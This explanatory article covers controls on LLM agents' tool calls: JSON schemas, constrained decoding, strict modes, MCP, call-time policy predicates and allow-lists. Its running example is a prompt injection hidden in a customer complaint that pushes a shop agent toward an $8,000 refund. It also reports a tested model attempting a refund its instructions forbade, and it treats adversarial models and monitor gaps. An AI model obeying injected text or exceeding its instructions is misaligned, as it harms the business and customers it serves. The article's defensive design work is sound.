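# Constraining what language models can do with tools: typed declarations, sandboxes and spending limits

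## What are these controls, and whom do they guard against?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To let one send an email, query a database or refund a purchase, a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary functions that another program runs at the model's request. The result is an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent, in the programmer Simon Willison's words, as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Developers place controls between the model's text and the functions, using conventional software such as type checkers, permission rules, isolated execution environments and spending limits. The ideas behind most of these controls are decades older than language models, but they now restrain a caller whose next request nobody can predict by reading its source code.

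### The tool-calling loop

The program that runs the model is the host. It works in a cycle:

1. The host sends the model the conversation so far, together with a list of tool declarations. Each declaration gives a function's name, a description in prose and the types of its parameters, usually in JSON Schema, a notation for the shape of data.
2. The model returns text. This may be an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
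3. The host parses the text and extracts the name and the arguments.
4. The host runs the function, or declines to.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies without a call, or when the host reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describe essentially the same sequence. The model receives the declaration and the result but never the function's code, and in Anthropic's words it "never runs anything on its own". Marc Brooker writes in his January 2026 post *Agent Safety is a Box* that inference by itself "doesn't do anything". Every effect, meaning anything a program does beyond computing a value, therefore goes through the host. This makes control possible without understanding what happens inside the model.

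Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the provider's own servers. The provider is then the host, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has run. People also read the model's replies and may act on them, and none of the controls described here governs that.

The fifth step causes most of the problems. Pirch and colleagues describe the loop as an algorithm built around a single list of messages. The list starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request, and it grows with every model output and tool result. The model reads the whole list on each round, so a web page or email that a tool fetched reaches it in the same list as the instructions from the person in charge.

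### A shop and an $80 order

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have three tools. The function `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` moves money, a document reader fetches messages and attachments, and a code tool runs short programs that the model writes, for instance to add up an invoice.

Order A-17 cost $80. The customer sends a complaint containing an instruction, hidden from human readers, to refund $8,000. The agent fetches the message with its document reader, the host adds the text to the conversation, and on the next round the model may return a call to `issue_refund` with the arguments "A-17" and 8000. The call is well formed because the function and the order both exist and 8000 is a number.

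The shop's rule is an example from Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. A refund may not exceed the original purchase price, and each order gets at most one. For A-17, that means a single payment of $80 or less. Brooker wants such rules in what he calls a box, a deterministic layer outside the agent. He argues that people build agents for their flexibility, and that any safety measure inside the agent reduces it. With the rule outside the agent, the shop can calculate the most it could pay in refunds. If its orders cost p₁, p₂, … pₙ, total refunds cannot exceed p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, whatever customers write in their messages. The rule doesn't check whether a customer deserves a refund, so it would allow an undeserved $80 refund for A-17.

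### Five places to put a control

A developer or provider can intervene at five points in the loop.

- While the model writes, the provider can block each token that would break the declared format, so that the call comes out with the right fields and types (OpenAI offers this as "strict mode").
- When the model submits a program instead of a single call, a compiler can reject it before it runs, as Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, do with a restricted form of the language Scala.
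- When the host is about to dispatch a call, it can compare the arguments with a policy and with current facts, such as the price of A-17.
- While code runs, a sandbox or monitor can stop individual operations; *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, checks the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system.
- As costs add up, the host or provider can halt an agent that has used its allowance of calls, tokens, time or money.

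A control has access to different information at each of these points. A format check that runs while the model is writing can't consult the shop's order book, so it accepts 8000 as readily as 80. A check at dispatch can look up the order, but it can inspect only what the agent declares. If the declared action is "run this program", the program may do many things that the call doesn't list. *Kairos* (2026) makes this objection to monitors at the dispatch layer and puts its own monitor lower down, where all input and output of an isolated agent must pass. A monitor there covers more of what the agent does but has less information about what those actions mean. Whether an effect is legitimate often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended. *Kairos* concedes that its monitor can only approximate the data's origin and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. The five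 points therefore complement one another, and a system that lets a model run code will probably need controls at several of them.

### Error, injection and adversary

Odersky and colleagues list misalignment, prompt injection, hallucination and simple error as reasons an agent might misuse a tool. Judging a control requires separating only three cases.

In the mildest case, the model makes a mistake, such as dropping a decimal point and turning 80.00 into 8000. Nobody is looking for an input that gets past the check, so a control that catches 95 per cent of such mistakes removes roughly 95 per cent of the harm. That estimate no longer holds once someone is trying to get past the control. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding paper of computer security, leaves features that only prevent mistakes out of its definition of protection. It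 says that such features may be good enough that any remaining breach is probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim they provide any security.

The second case is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve them for interview. He explains that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, but he doubts that an equivalent fix for language models will ever exist. He advises assuming that an attacker who can reach the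 model's input can reach its tools, and putting deterministic safeguards on the model's actions.

Such attacks happen outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The attacks' success rate depends heavily on the model. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 41,824 attacks on 19 models that had a command line and 40 realistic tasks. On average, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, from 3.2 per cent for the most resistant model to 41.9 per cent for the least. Warnings in the prompt cut the success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent on a subset of especially vulnerable cases.

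Most of those models are behind the current frontier, and newer ones do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports a 2.0 per cent attack success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. These improvements reduce the shop's expected loss but don't cap it, because anyone can write to customer service as often as they like, and a single successful attempt is enough to get an $8,000 refund.

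In the third case, the model itself is the adversary. Training or tampering has given it aims that conflict with its user's, and it looks for tool calls that serve them. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", but designers of controls often assume the worst. Odersky and colleagues allow for a cloud-hosted model that is "a fully cooperating attacker". Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of an operating system, the host to the kernel (the privileged core that decides what programs may do), and tools to the services that programs request from it. A kernel must stay secure whatever its users do, and they require the same of the host.

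If the shop enforces Brooker's rule correctly, it blocks the $8,000 refund in all three cases. The cases still need to be kept apart because other controls work very differently from one to the next. A line in the prompt asking the model to double-check large refunds helps against error, is unreliable against injection and is useless against an adversarial model. The influence of an injected message depends on what its author managed to guess about the system. An adversarial model reads the tool declarations, sees each refusal and can adapt over many rounds. It also writes the programs that the code-running tool executes.

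Some controls guarantee that the effects will satisfy a rule whatever text the model produces. Such a guarantee covers an adversary, and therefore also a misled or careless model. Other claims report test results, such as that a model misbehaved 2 per cent of the time, and hold only for the model and inputs tested. A developer who reads that a tool "prevents" something needs to know which kind of claim it is.

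### What has to work for a guarantee to hold

Even a guarantee that covers every possible text holds only if certain components outside the model all work correctly. These components are called the trusted base. For the refund rule, they include the code that compares the amount with the price, the database that stores the price, the record of earlier refunds and the payment function. If someone changes the price of A-17 to $8,000, the check will approve an $8,000 refund even though its code is working correctly.

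Good papers list the components their guarantees depend on. Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, their own library, the runtime that executes the checked code and, optionally, a local model that processes confidential text. They distrust the main model, all the code it submits and everything it reads from outside. Their guarantee is therefore narrow. A hostile document may still influence the agent, but any code the agent submits must pass the type checker. *Agenra* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs for its system's central checks, but acknowledges that they don't cover several things, including the Python code that passes calls to the checker and the behaviour of external tools. The system's monitor also confirms that a human approval exists and marks it as used, but it does not assess whether the reviewer judged well.

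Sometimes the trusted base includes another language model. When a request falls outside its prepared list of safe operations, *AgentBouncer* uses a second model to judge whether the operation is necessary and safe. This may well be useful in practice, but any claim about blocking misled agents then depends on nobody misleading the second model.

A trusted base can be sound and still leave some routes unchecked. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, states the principle of complete mediation: "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For an agent, this means that every effect must pass through the check. The shop's rule applies only to `issue_refund`, so if the code-running tool can also reach the payment service, the agent can make refunds that the rule doesn't limit. The same passage recommends scepticism towards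 systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions, because the authority may have changed since. That concern applies to *AgentBouncer*, which remembers its decisions for the rest of a run and can extend an approval to everything beneath a given folder or other resource.

Complete mediation is hard to establish. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. The system's developer first reported that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test in July 2026 counted 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. Pirch and colleagues found similar gaps when they examined four popular open-source agents. One of them, IronClaw, sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

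The companion principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should hold only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, translates both principles into tool permissions, limits on arguments, user confirmations and sandboxing. In the shop, the code-running tool needs no payment credentials, and the document reader needs no access to other customers' files.

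David C passes on a stricter version, from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer can't issue refunds, so an agent that has just read a customer's message couldn't either. That would stop the $8,000 payment, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job, which is to read complaints and pay the valid ones. The shop can still remove smaller privileges from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. If the conversation is already linked to an order, the application's own code can supply the `order_id`, and no hidden instruction can then redirect the refund to a different order. In the example, the shop leaves both arguments to the model, so error or manipulation could affect either the order or the amount.

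## What does a typed tool declaration guarantee about a call?

A developer could declare the shop's refund tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "For example A-17"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
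    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

JSON is a text format that writes an object as names and values inside braces. The part under `input_schema` is a JSON Schema, a JSON object whose keywords restrict what another one may contain. Here `properties` gives each argument a type, `required` rules out a call that omits either argument, and `additionalProperties: false` rules out any other argument. The arguments `{"order_id": "A-17", "amount": 80}` satisfy the schema. They would fail if the model wrote the amount as `"80"`, because the quotation marks make it a string. Other keywords can list the permitted values (`enum`), give a pattern that a string must match (`pattern`) or bound a number (`minimum` and `maximum`). The descriptions are prose for the model, and no program enforces them.

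The provider's decoder can enforce the rest while the model generates the call, and a validator in the host can enforce it after the call arrives.

### Deriving the schema from ordinary types

Developers needn't write schemas by hand. Pydantic, a Python library, derives one from a class:

```python
class Refund(BaseModel):
    order_id: str
    amount: float = Field(ge=0, le=500)
```

Pydantic translates `str` into the JSON Schema type "string" and `float` into "number". It turns the two bounds into `minimum: 0` and `maximum: 500`, which would suit a shop that sells nothing for more than $500, and marks both fields as required because neither has a default. Zod does the same in TypeScript, where the equivalent line is `z.object({ order_id: z.string(), amount: z.number().min(0).max(500) })`. OpenAI supplies helpers that turn either kind of definition into a tool declaration, though they don't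 support every feature of the two libraries.

The developer can use the same definition to produce the schema for the provider and to check the arguments that come back. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide recommends this because a hand-written schema and the program's own types can stop matching when somebody edits only one of them.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, a bracket or a few digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it draws one. Constrained decoding acts between these two operations. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general algorithm, which for a tool call runs as follows.

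1. An engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that is meant to generate exactly the texts the schema allows.
2. The engine reads the text written so far and finds the corresponding state of the grammar.
3. From that state it computes A, the set of tokens that can come next and still leave a way to finish a valid call.
4. The model computes its usual probability p(x) for every token x.
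5. The engine sets the probability of each token outside A to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again: p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), where the sum runs over all y in A.
6. The program draws a token from p′, appends it and goes back to the second step. The token that ends the text belongs to A only once the call is complete.

Suppose the model has read the customer's hidden instruction and has written `{"order_id": "A-17", "amount": ` so far. The schema requires a number next. With invented probabilities, and treating 8000 as a single token, the step might look like this:

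| Next token | p | In A? | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `80` | 0.50 | yes | 0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83 |
| `"` (starts a string) | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| `$` | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| `8000` | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17 |

By removing two malformed ways of writing the amount, the engine has raised the chance of an $8,000 refund from 10 to 17 per cent. The decoder is working correctly, because 8000 is a permitted number and rescaling keeps the ratio between permitted tokens at five to one. If the program draws `80`, the amount can still become 8000, because the next set A contains more digits, a decimal point, an exponent and the closing brace.

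At other points the grammar allows only one continuation. After the opening brace, an engine that fixes the order of the fields allows only `"order_id"`, and some engines then insert the text without running the model. In tests by Geng and colleagues on function-call schemas, using a model with eight billion parameters, this shortcut let an engine called Guidance generate tokens in a median of 6.4 milliseconds each, compared with 15.4 without any constraint. Another engine, Outlines, took 30.3.

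Computing A is harder than the refund example suggests, because token boundaries don't match the grammar's. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, give the example of a single token that contains two closing braces. If the enclosing object still lacks a required field, the first brace is valid and the second is an error. The engine therefore needs a stack of unfinished objects as well as a position in the text. If the fields may come in any order, it must also track which ones the model has already written. A set of k required fields has 2ᵏ subsets, and Cao and colleagues prove that a finite automaton accepting every order needs at least that many states, or 1,024 for ten fields. Both OpenAI and Anthropic fix the order of the fields.

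Choosing one token at a time can also distort the result. Suppose the refund tool has a third field, `reason`, that permits only "wrong address" and "other", and the customer received a jumper in the wrong colour. The model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "other" a probability of 0.1. After "wrong", it gives "colour" 0.99 and "address" 0.01. The decoder allows "wrong" but then permits only "address", so it records a wrong address 90 per cent of the time. If it weighted the complete values instead, "wrong address" would get 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "other" would get 0.1, so it would choose "other" about 92 per cent of the time.

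*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites 2024 research that found this kind of drift towards valid but worse answers. It is less clear how much the drift matters in practice. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved results on downstream tasks by up to 4 per cent, while *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from long documents, found that accuracy can fall.

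### What the providers' strict modes promise

OpenAI launched strict mode in August 2024. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that the new model with strict mode followed complex schemas in 100 per cent of OpenAI's tests, compared with less than 40 per cent for a GPT-4 model from the previous year. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* page offers the same kind of guarantee for Claude. The tool's name is always one that the developer supplied, and the arguments match the schema. The page gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers and might otherwise receive the word "two" or the string "2".

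The decoder runs outside the model, so in principle the guarantee covers an adversarial model as well as a careless one. But it holds only for the keywords the provider has implemented, and both providers document exceptions. The table shows the situation in autumn 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on numbers | Not supported | Supported, except on fine-tuned models |
| Optional parameters | At most 24 per request | None; a field may allow null instead |
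| Recursive schemas | Not supported | Supported |
| Size limits | 20 strict tools and 16 parameters with union types per request | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values per schema |
| Output may break the schema after | A refusal or a cut-off response | A refusal or a cut-off response |
| Capitalisation of enum values | Not guaranteed | No exception listed |

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page attributes most of its limits to how schemas compile into grammars. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and parameters with union types (such as a string or null) take especially heavy computation to compile. Requests within the numerical limits can still fail if the combined grammar grows too large or takes longer than 180 seconds to compile. Anthropic advises developers with many tools to reserve strict mode for those where a malformed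 call would do real damage. The refund tool is presumably one of these.

The missing number bounds matter more to the shop. Claude's strict mode returns an error if a schema contains `maximum: 500`, and it doesn't support limits on string length either. Structured replies use the same schema subset as strict tools. For these replies, most of Anthropic's client libraries move the bound from the schema to the field's description, then check the reply against the original schema in the developer's own program. Some helpers, including the TypeScript one for plain JSON Schemas, skip this check. The limit of 500 then appears in the description as an instruction to the model, but neither the API nor the helper enforces it.

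The host needs to handle the exceptions. A refusal arrives with a normal success code, and its text need not follow the schema. A response that hits its token limit may stop in the middle of a call. Most parsers would reject the fragment, but a host that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing brace could turn $79.50 into $7. The capitalisation exception is easier to miss because the response completes without warning. In Anthropic's example, a list contains "Conversation topic 3", but Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3". Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values.

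OpenAI's strict mode can be off without the developer realizing it. If a developer sets `strict: true` on a schema that the service can't enforce, the request fails with an explanation. If the developer leaves the setting out, the older Chat Completions interface doesn't use strict mode, while the newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema and falls back to "best-effort" calling if it can't. The only sign of this fallback is the value `strict: false` in the response. Strict mode also switches off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

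Requiring every field can produce bad data. OpenAI warns that a model that always tries to follow the schema may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. For example, if a customer complains without mentioning an order, the model can't leave a required `order_id` field empty unless the schema allows null as well as a string.

### Which schemas do the engines really enforce?

A provider's list of keywords describes what its engine should do. To measure what engines do in practice, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, function-calling datasets and service interfaces, and ran six systems on most of them. They define three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a system accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the system's outputs in the experiment conform to the schema. True coverage is the share for which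 the system permits exactly the texts that the schema permits. Experiments generally can't measure true coverage, because a schema can have infinitely many valid texts. Dividing empirical by declared coverage gives a compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can rely on an engine that has accepted a schema.

The best system covered about twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial services of the time, from OpenAI and Google, had very high compliance rates but the lowest coverage on all but one dataset. Geng and colleagues infer that their engineers had implemented only the features they could support reliably. The drawback of limited support is that a service may reject a complicated schema outright. *ExtractBench* includes such a schema, for CVs, and the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected it, so they produced no valid outputs. When the schema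 was simply part of the prompt, 26 of 42 outputs were valid.

Those results are from January 2025 and February 2026, and the engines have changed since. *XGrammar-2* (2026), a newer version of a widely used open-source engine, compiles most of the benchmark's schemas in under a millisecond. Coverage has improved less than speed. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues reported that the engine they built for diffusion language models, which write many tokens at once, compiled 81.4 per cent of 5,754 schemas from the same benchmark. Of the 1,072 failures, 789 came from schema features the engine doesn't support and 274 from limits on time, memory or size.

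Cao and colleagues also looked for failures that are silent, unlike a failure to compile. They gave XGrammar, in its strict setting, 305 schemas that their own engine had rejected because of two difficult keywords, `oneOf` (exactly one of several alternatives must hold) and `allOf` (all of them must). XGrammar accepted 298. For 124 of the schemas, a search found at least one complete JSON text that XGrammar's grammar allowed and the schema forbade. In one case, the schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number. The value 0 is both, so it should fail, but XGrammar allowed it.

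This audit targeted hard cases, so it gives no overall error rate. It also didn't measure how often a model would write the offending texts. That frequency matters for a model that merely makes mistakes, but against injection or an adversarial model, what matters is which texts the grammar admits. The commercial services may have similar gaps or none. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that vendors' features differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, even from one version to the next.

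The shop can avoid relying on any of this by validating the arguments in its host. Before `issue_refund` runs, a standard JSON Schema validator or the Pydantic class checks the complete arguments against the original schema, including `maximum: 500`. This catches invalid arguments whether they result from unsupported keywords, silent fallbacks, truncated calls or engine bugs. The shop then has to trust only the validator and the code that passes the validated arguments, unchanged, to the function. Anthropic advertises strict mode as removing the need to "validate and retry tool calls", but the shop should still validate. The validator would be enough by itself for safety, while constrained decoding reduces the rounds the agent needs to correct malformed calls.

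### When the tools belong to someone else

So far the shop has written its own tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a host use another organisation's tools. That organisation runs a server, which publishes the declarations and carries out the calls, and the host connects to it through a client. Each side then has to decide how much of the other's data to trust.

The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 divides the checking between servers and clients. Its *Tools* page requires servers to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. It strongly recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, set timeouts, keep logs and validate results before passing them to the model. If a tool declares an output schema, the server must follow it and the client should check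 that it has.

The stricter duty on servers makes sense because a server can't tell whether the client's model ran in strict mode, or whether a model produced the call at all. A client can't confirm through the protocol that a server validates or limits anything, so a host developer who depends on a rate limit should also count calls locally. Even a result that matches its output schema can carry an injected instruction in a text field, or be long enough to increase the bill.

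MCP declarations can include annotations that describe a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Suppose the shop's host requires human confirmation for every call except those to read-only tools. If the host relied on annotations to identify those tools, any server could exempt its own tools by marking them read-only. The shop can still use annotations for purposes such as choosing an icon, but it needs its own list of harmless tools to set permissions.

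The revision also lets servers publish input schemas that use conditions, references and combinations such as `oneOf` and `allOf` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A reference can point to a definition at an outside web address, but clients and servers must not fetch such addresses automatically, because the schema's author could otherwise make the host send requests to addresses the author chose. Implementers should also limit schema depth and validation time.

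Strict modes don't fully support these richer schemas. OpenAI lists `anyOf` as the only supported way to combine schemas, and Anthropic lists `anyOf` and a limited form of `allOf`. A server can therefore publish a legal declaration that neither provider can enforce during decoding. XGrammar also did badly on `oneOf` and `allOf`. A host that connects to outside servers probably needs its own validator more than a host whose developer wrote every schema.

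### A name and a capability

The July revision also affects what an argument means, because it removes sessions, the first change listed on the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page. Previously, a server could recognise a client across calls by a session identifier that the model didn't see. Now a server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model supplies it as an ordinary argument on later calls.

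The handle passes through the conversation, so a model can confuse it with another one or copy one from a document it has read. The Model Context Protocol specification, in non-binding guidance for authenticated servers (those that know who is calling), says that "a handle is a name, not a capability". In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable value that gives whoever holds it permission to use something, whereas a name only identifies the thing. The server should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

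An unauthenticated server can't verify who is calling, so its handles work as permissions, and anyone who presents one gets access. For these servers, the guidance recommends long random handles that expire.

The shop's order numbers are names in this sense. Customers print them, forward them and mention them in complaints, so a call containing "A-17" is no evidence that the person in the conversation placed order A-17. The refund service has to look up the order's owner and identify whom the agent is acting for. If the agent uses one staff account for all customers, the caller is always the shop, which may refund any order, so the check always passes. MCP lets each request carry credentials, and a server may vary its list of tools according to them, so the refund tool might never be listed for an agent acting with a customer's own permissions.

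### Well formed and wrong

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured separately whether outputs were valid and whether they were correct. It tested five models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the five produced valid output between 78.6 and 92.9 per cent of the time. With either of two constrained decoding engines, all five reached 100 per cent. The constraints also removed some content errors. Two models had been writing receipt prices as text, and when the decoder forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct.

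Other errors remained under constraint. One task needed two calls, a web search and then an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema permitted that because it required at least one call. Another model made both calls under constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which the schema allowed because it declared the field only as a string. Current frontier models would rarely fail tasks like these, but a decoder that enforces only the schema couldn't prevent these errors in a model of any size.

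A larger experiment by Cao and colleagues shows that a model can produce only valid output and still get most answers wrong. They tested a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, on 2,495 function-calling problems under two versions of the same schemas. Every output was valid under both versions, but 37.27 per cent of the answers were correct when the fields had to come in a fixed order, compared with 81.56 per cent when they could come in any order. Counting schema errors would not have revealed this difference.

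For some parameters, the type restricts almost nothing. The Model Context Protocol specification has an example tool, `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query, both strings. SQL is the standard language for databases, and the query string could read one row or delete a table. OpenAI's guide describes "custom tools", which accept any text, and gives an example that executes arbitrary Python. Declaring a shell command as a string is no more restrictive. In each case the declaration constrains the form of the call, but the schema doesn't examine the program inside it. Limiting what such programs do requires a type checker for their language or a sandbox.

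Developers can sometimes restrict what the string may contain instead. OpenAI lets them attach a grammar to a custom tool, written as a regular expression or in a notation called Lark, and the decoder enforces it as it does a schema. One example in OpenAI's guide allows only whole numbers joined by plus and minus signs. The shop gave its agent a code tool partly to add up invoices. If that were the tool's only job, a similar grammar that also allowed decimal points would be enough, and no text that fits it could open a file or contact another machine. The shop would lose the flexibility of a real programming language. OpenAI also warns that complicated grammars may be rejected or may push the model into long, repetitive and wrong output.

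The same approach can also cover the refund. The $8,000 call satisfies the declaration at the start of this section. A fixed `maximum: 500` would stop it but would still allow a $500 refund on an $80 order. On OpenAI's service, which supports number bounds, the host could write a new schema for each conversation. For a customer asking about order A-17, it could set `enum: ["A-17"]` for the order and `maximum: 80` for the amount. The decoder would then block 8000 while the model was still writing the call. This protection would depend on the host's code, which would have to look up the order and price beforehand, and each new schema would add a delay while the provider compiled it.

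Even this schema can't express the second half of the shop's rule, that each order gets at most one refund. The model can call `issue_refund` with "A-17" and 80, then make the identical call on the next round. Both calls have the right fields, the right types and a permitted amount. The host can tell them apart only by checking the record of past refunds when the second call arrives.

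## How does a runtime decide whether a well-formed call may run?

Before running a parsed tool call, the host can apply a call-time rule. This is a deterministic check of the call against policy and current state, such as the shop's order records.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built around this check. The runtime treats every call the model returns as a proposal. It looks up the tool, then passes the call to a decision function that takes the tool, the arguments, the session state and the policy in force as inputs. The function allows the call, denies it, or asks the host or user to confirm it. After a denial, the model gets a message telling it not to attempt the same action by other means. The model may ignore the message, but its next proposal goes through the same function.

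The shop's check also needs the caller's identity, which must come from verified credentials, not from an argument the model writes. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support desk lets the agent send a reply only if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model writes that argument, so the rule may hold back uncertain replies in ordinary use, but it doesn't constrain a model that a customer's message has manipulated. Jin and colleagues disclaim any formal guarantee of safety and report no quantitative evaluation, so Agentao illustrates the design but doesn't show how well it works.

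A developer could instead write the policy into the model's instructions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents for a simulated shop and airline. Without an outside check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 per cent. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund although its instructions forbade it. With the checks in the runtime, both models reached 100 per cent. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the runtime enforces the same policies that the test measures, so the lower figures are more informative. Current models probably do better than these two.

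### The refund rule as a predicate

A predicate is an expression that is either true or false for given inputs. Brooker's rule becomes:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount) if
    amount ≤ price(order)  and  refunds(order) = 0
```

The order and the amount come from the call. The host looks up `price` and `refunds` in the shop's own records, which the model can't edit. For A-17, three calls in a row give these results:

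| Call | amount ≤ price | refunds = 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-17, $8,000 | 8000 ≤ 80, false | 0 = 0, true | Deny |
| A-17, $80 | 80 ≤ 80, true | 0 = 0, true | Allow, and record one refund |
| A-17, $80 again | 80 ≤ 80, true | 1 = 0, false | Deny |

The denied call leaves the count at zero. If the host counted attempts instead of payments, an injected message could use up the refund the customer was entitled to.

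The predicate still needs a lower bound on the amount, because −80 is also less than 80. A shop could allow several partial refunds by replacing the count with a running total and requiring amount + refunded(order) ≤ price(order). The maximum total refund per order would stay the same.

Brooker gives a sample policy in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, that allows a refund if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is below $500. Like a fixed maximum in the schema, this policy would stop the $8,000 call but allow repeated $499 refunds on A-17. To enforce the rule Brooker states in words, the policy engine would need the price and the refund count as further inputs, or the refund service would have to check them itself. Checking in the refund service would also cover any payment route that bypasses the agent's host.

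### Checking and recording in one step

A model can return several calls in one response, and the shop may have many conversations running at once. Suppose two $80 refunds for A-17 arrive together:

1. The check for the first call reads a count of zero and allows it.
2. The check for the second call also reads zero and allows it.
3. The host pays the first refund and records it.
4. The host pays the second refund and records it.

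The shop has paid $160, although both checks evaluated the predicate correctly. In Agentao's simplified pseudo-code, the runtime decides on every call in a response, runs the approved ones and only then updates the state. Agentao does run calls to the same tool one at a time, but only after it has decided on all of them.

The host has to check the refund count and record the refund in one atomic step, so that no other check can read the count in between. A database can lock the order's record during the step, or refuse to store more than one refund for the same order. The host should record the refund before paying it, because if it paid first and crashed before recording the refund, the count would stay at zero.

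Recording the refund first has a drawback too. If the payment service doesn't reply, the host can't tell whether the money has moved. It has to mark the refund as pending until it finds out, so the customer may wait for money they are owed. If the host deletes the record and tries again, it could pay the customer twice.

### Lists of tools and patterns over commands

The simplest rules checked at call time match a tool by name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps lists of tools to allow, ask about and deny. It applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad denial. OpenAI's *Rules* page describes a similar scheme for commands in its Codex agent, where the strictest matching rule applies. Docker's agent runtime applies allow rules before ask rules. A call that matches both would run without a prompt in Docker's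 runtime but need confirmation in Claude Code, so a developer who copied lists from Claude Code to Docker could lose a safeguard without seeing an error.

The lists also need a default for tools they don't mention. In Agentao's pseudo-code, an unmatched call runs unless someone registered the tool as needing confirmation. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, refusing anything without explicit permission, because people soon notice when a system wrongly refuses them but may never notice that a prohibition is missing.

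A list of tools works well when each tool does one thing. For the shop, it can allow or forbid refunds, but it can't allow an $80 refund and forbid an $8,000 one. It is least useful for a shell, a single tool that runs any command, so coding agents add rules that match patterns in the command's text. A Codex rule pairs the first words of a command with a decision. Its author can include examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the rule. Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each part against the rules, but it treats a script with more complicated features as one unit.

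Matching command text is brittle because many different texts can produce the same effect, and what a command does may depend on files and settings that the text doesn't show. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns over command arguments "fragile" and says that a rule against a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin teaching slides describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents. They add that rules on tool calls don't govern the processes those calls start, which a sandbox has to restrict.

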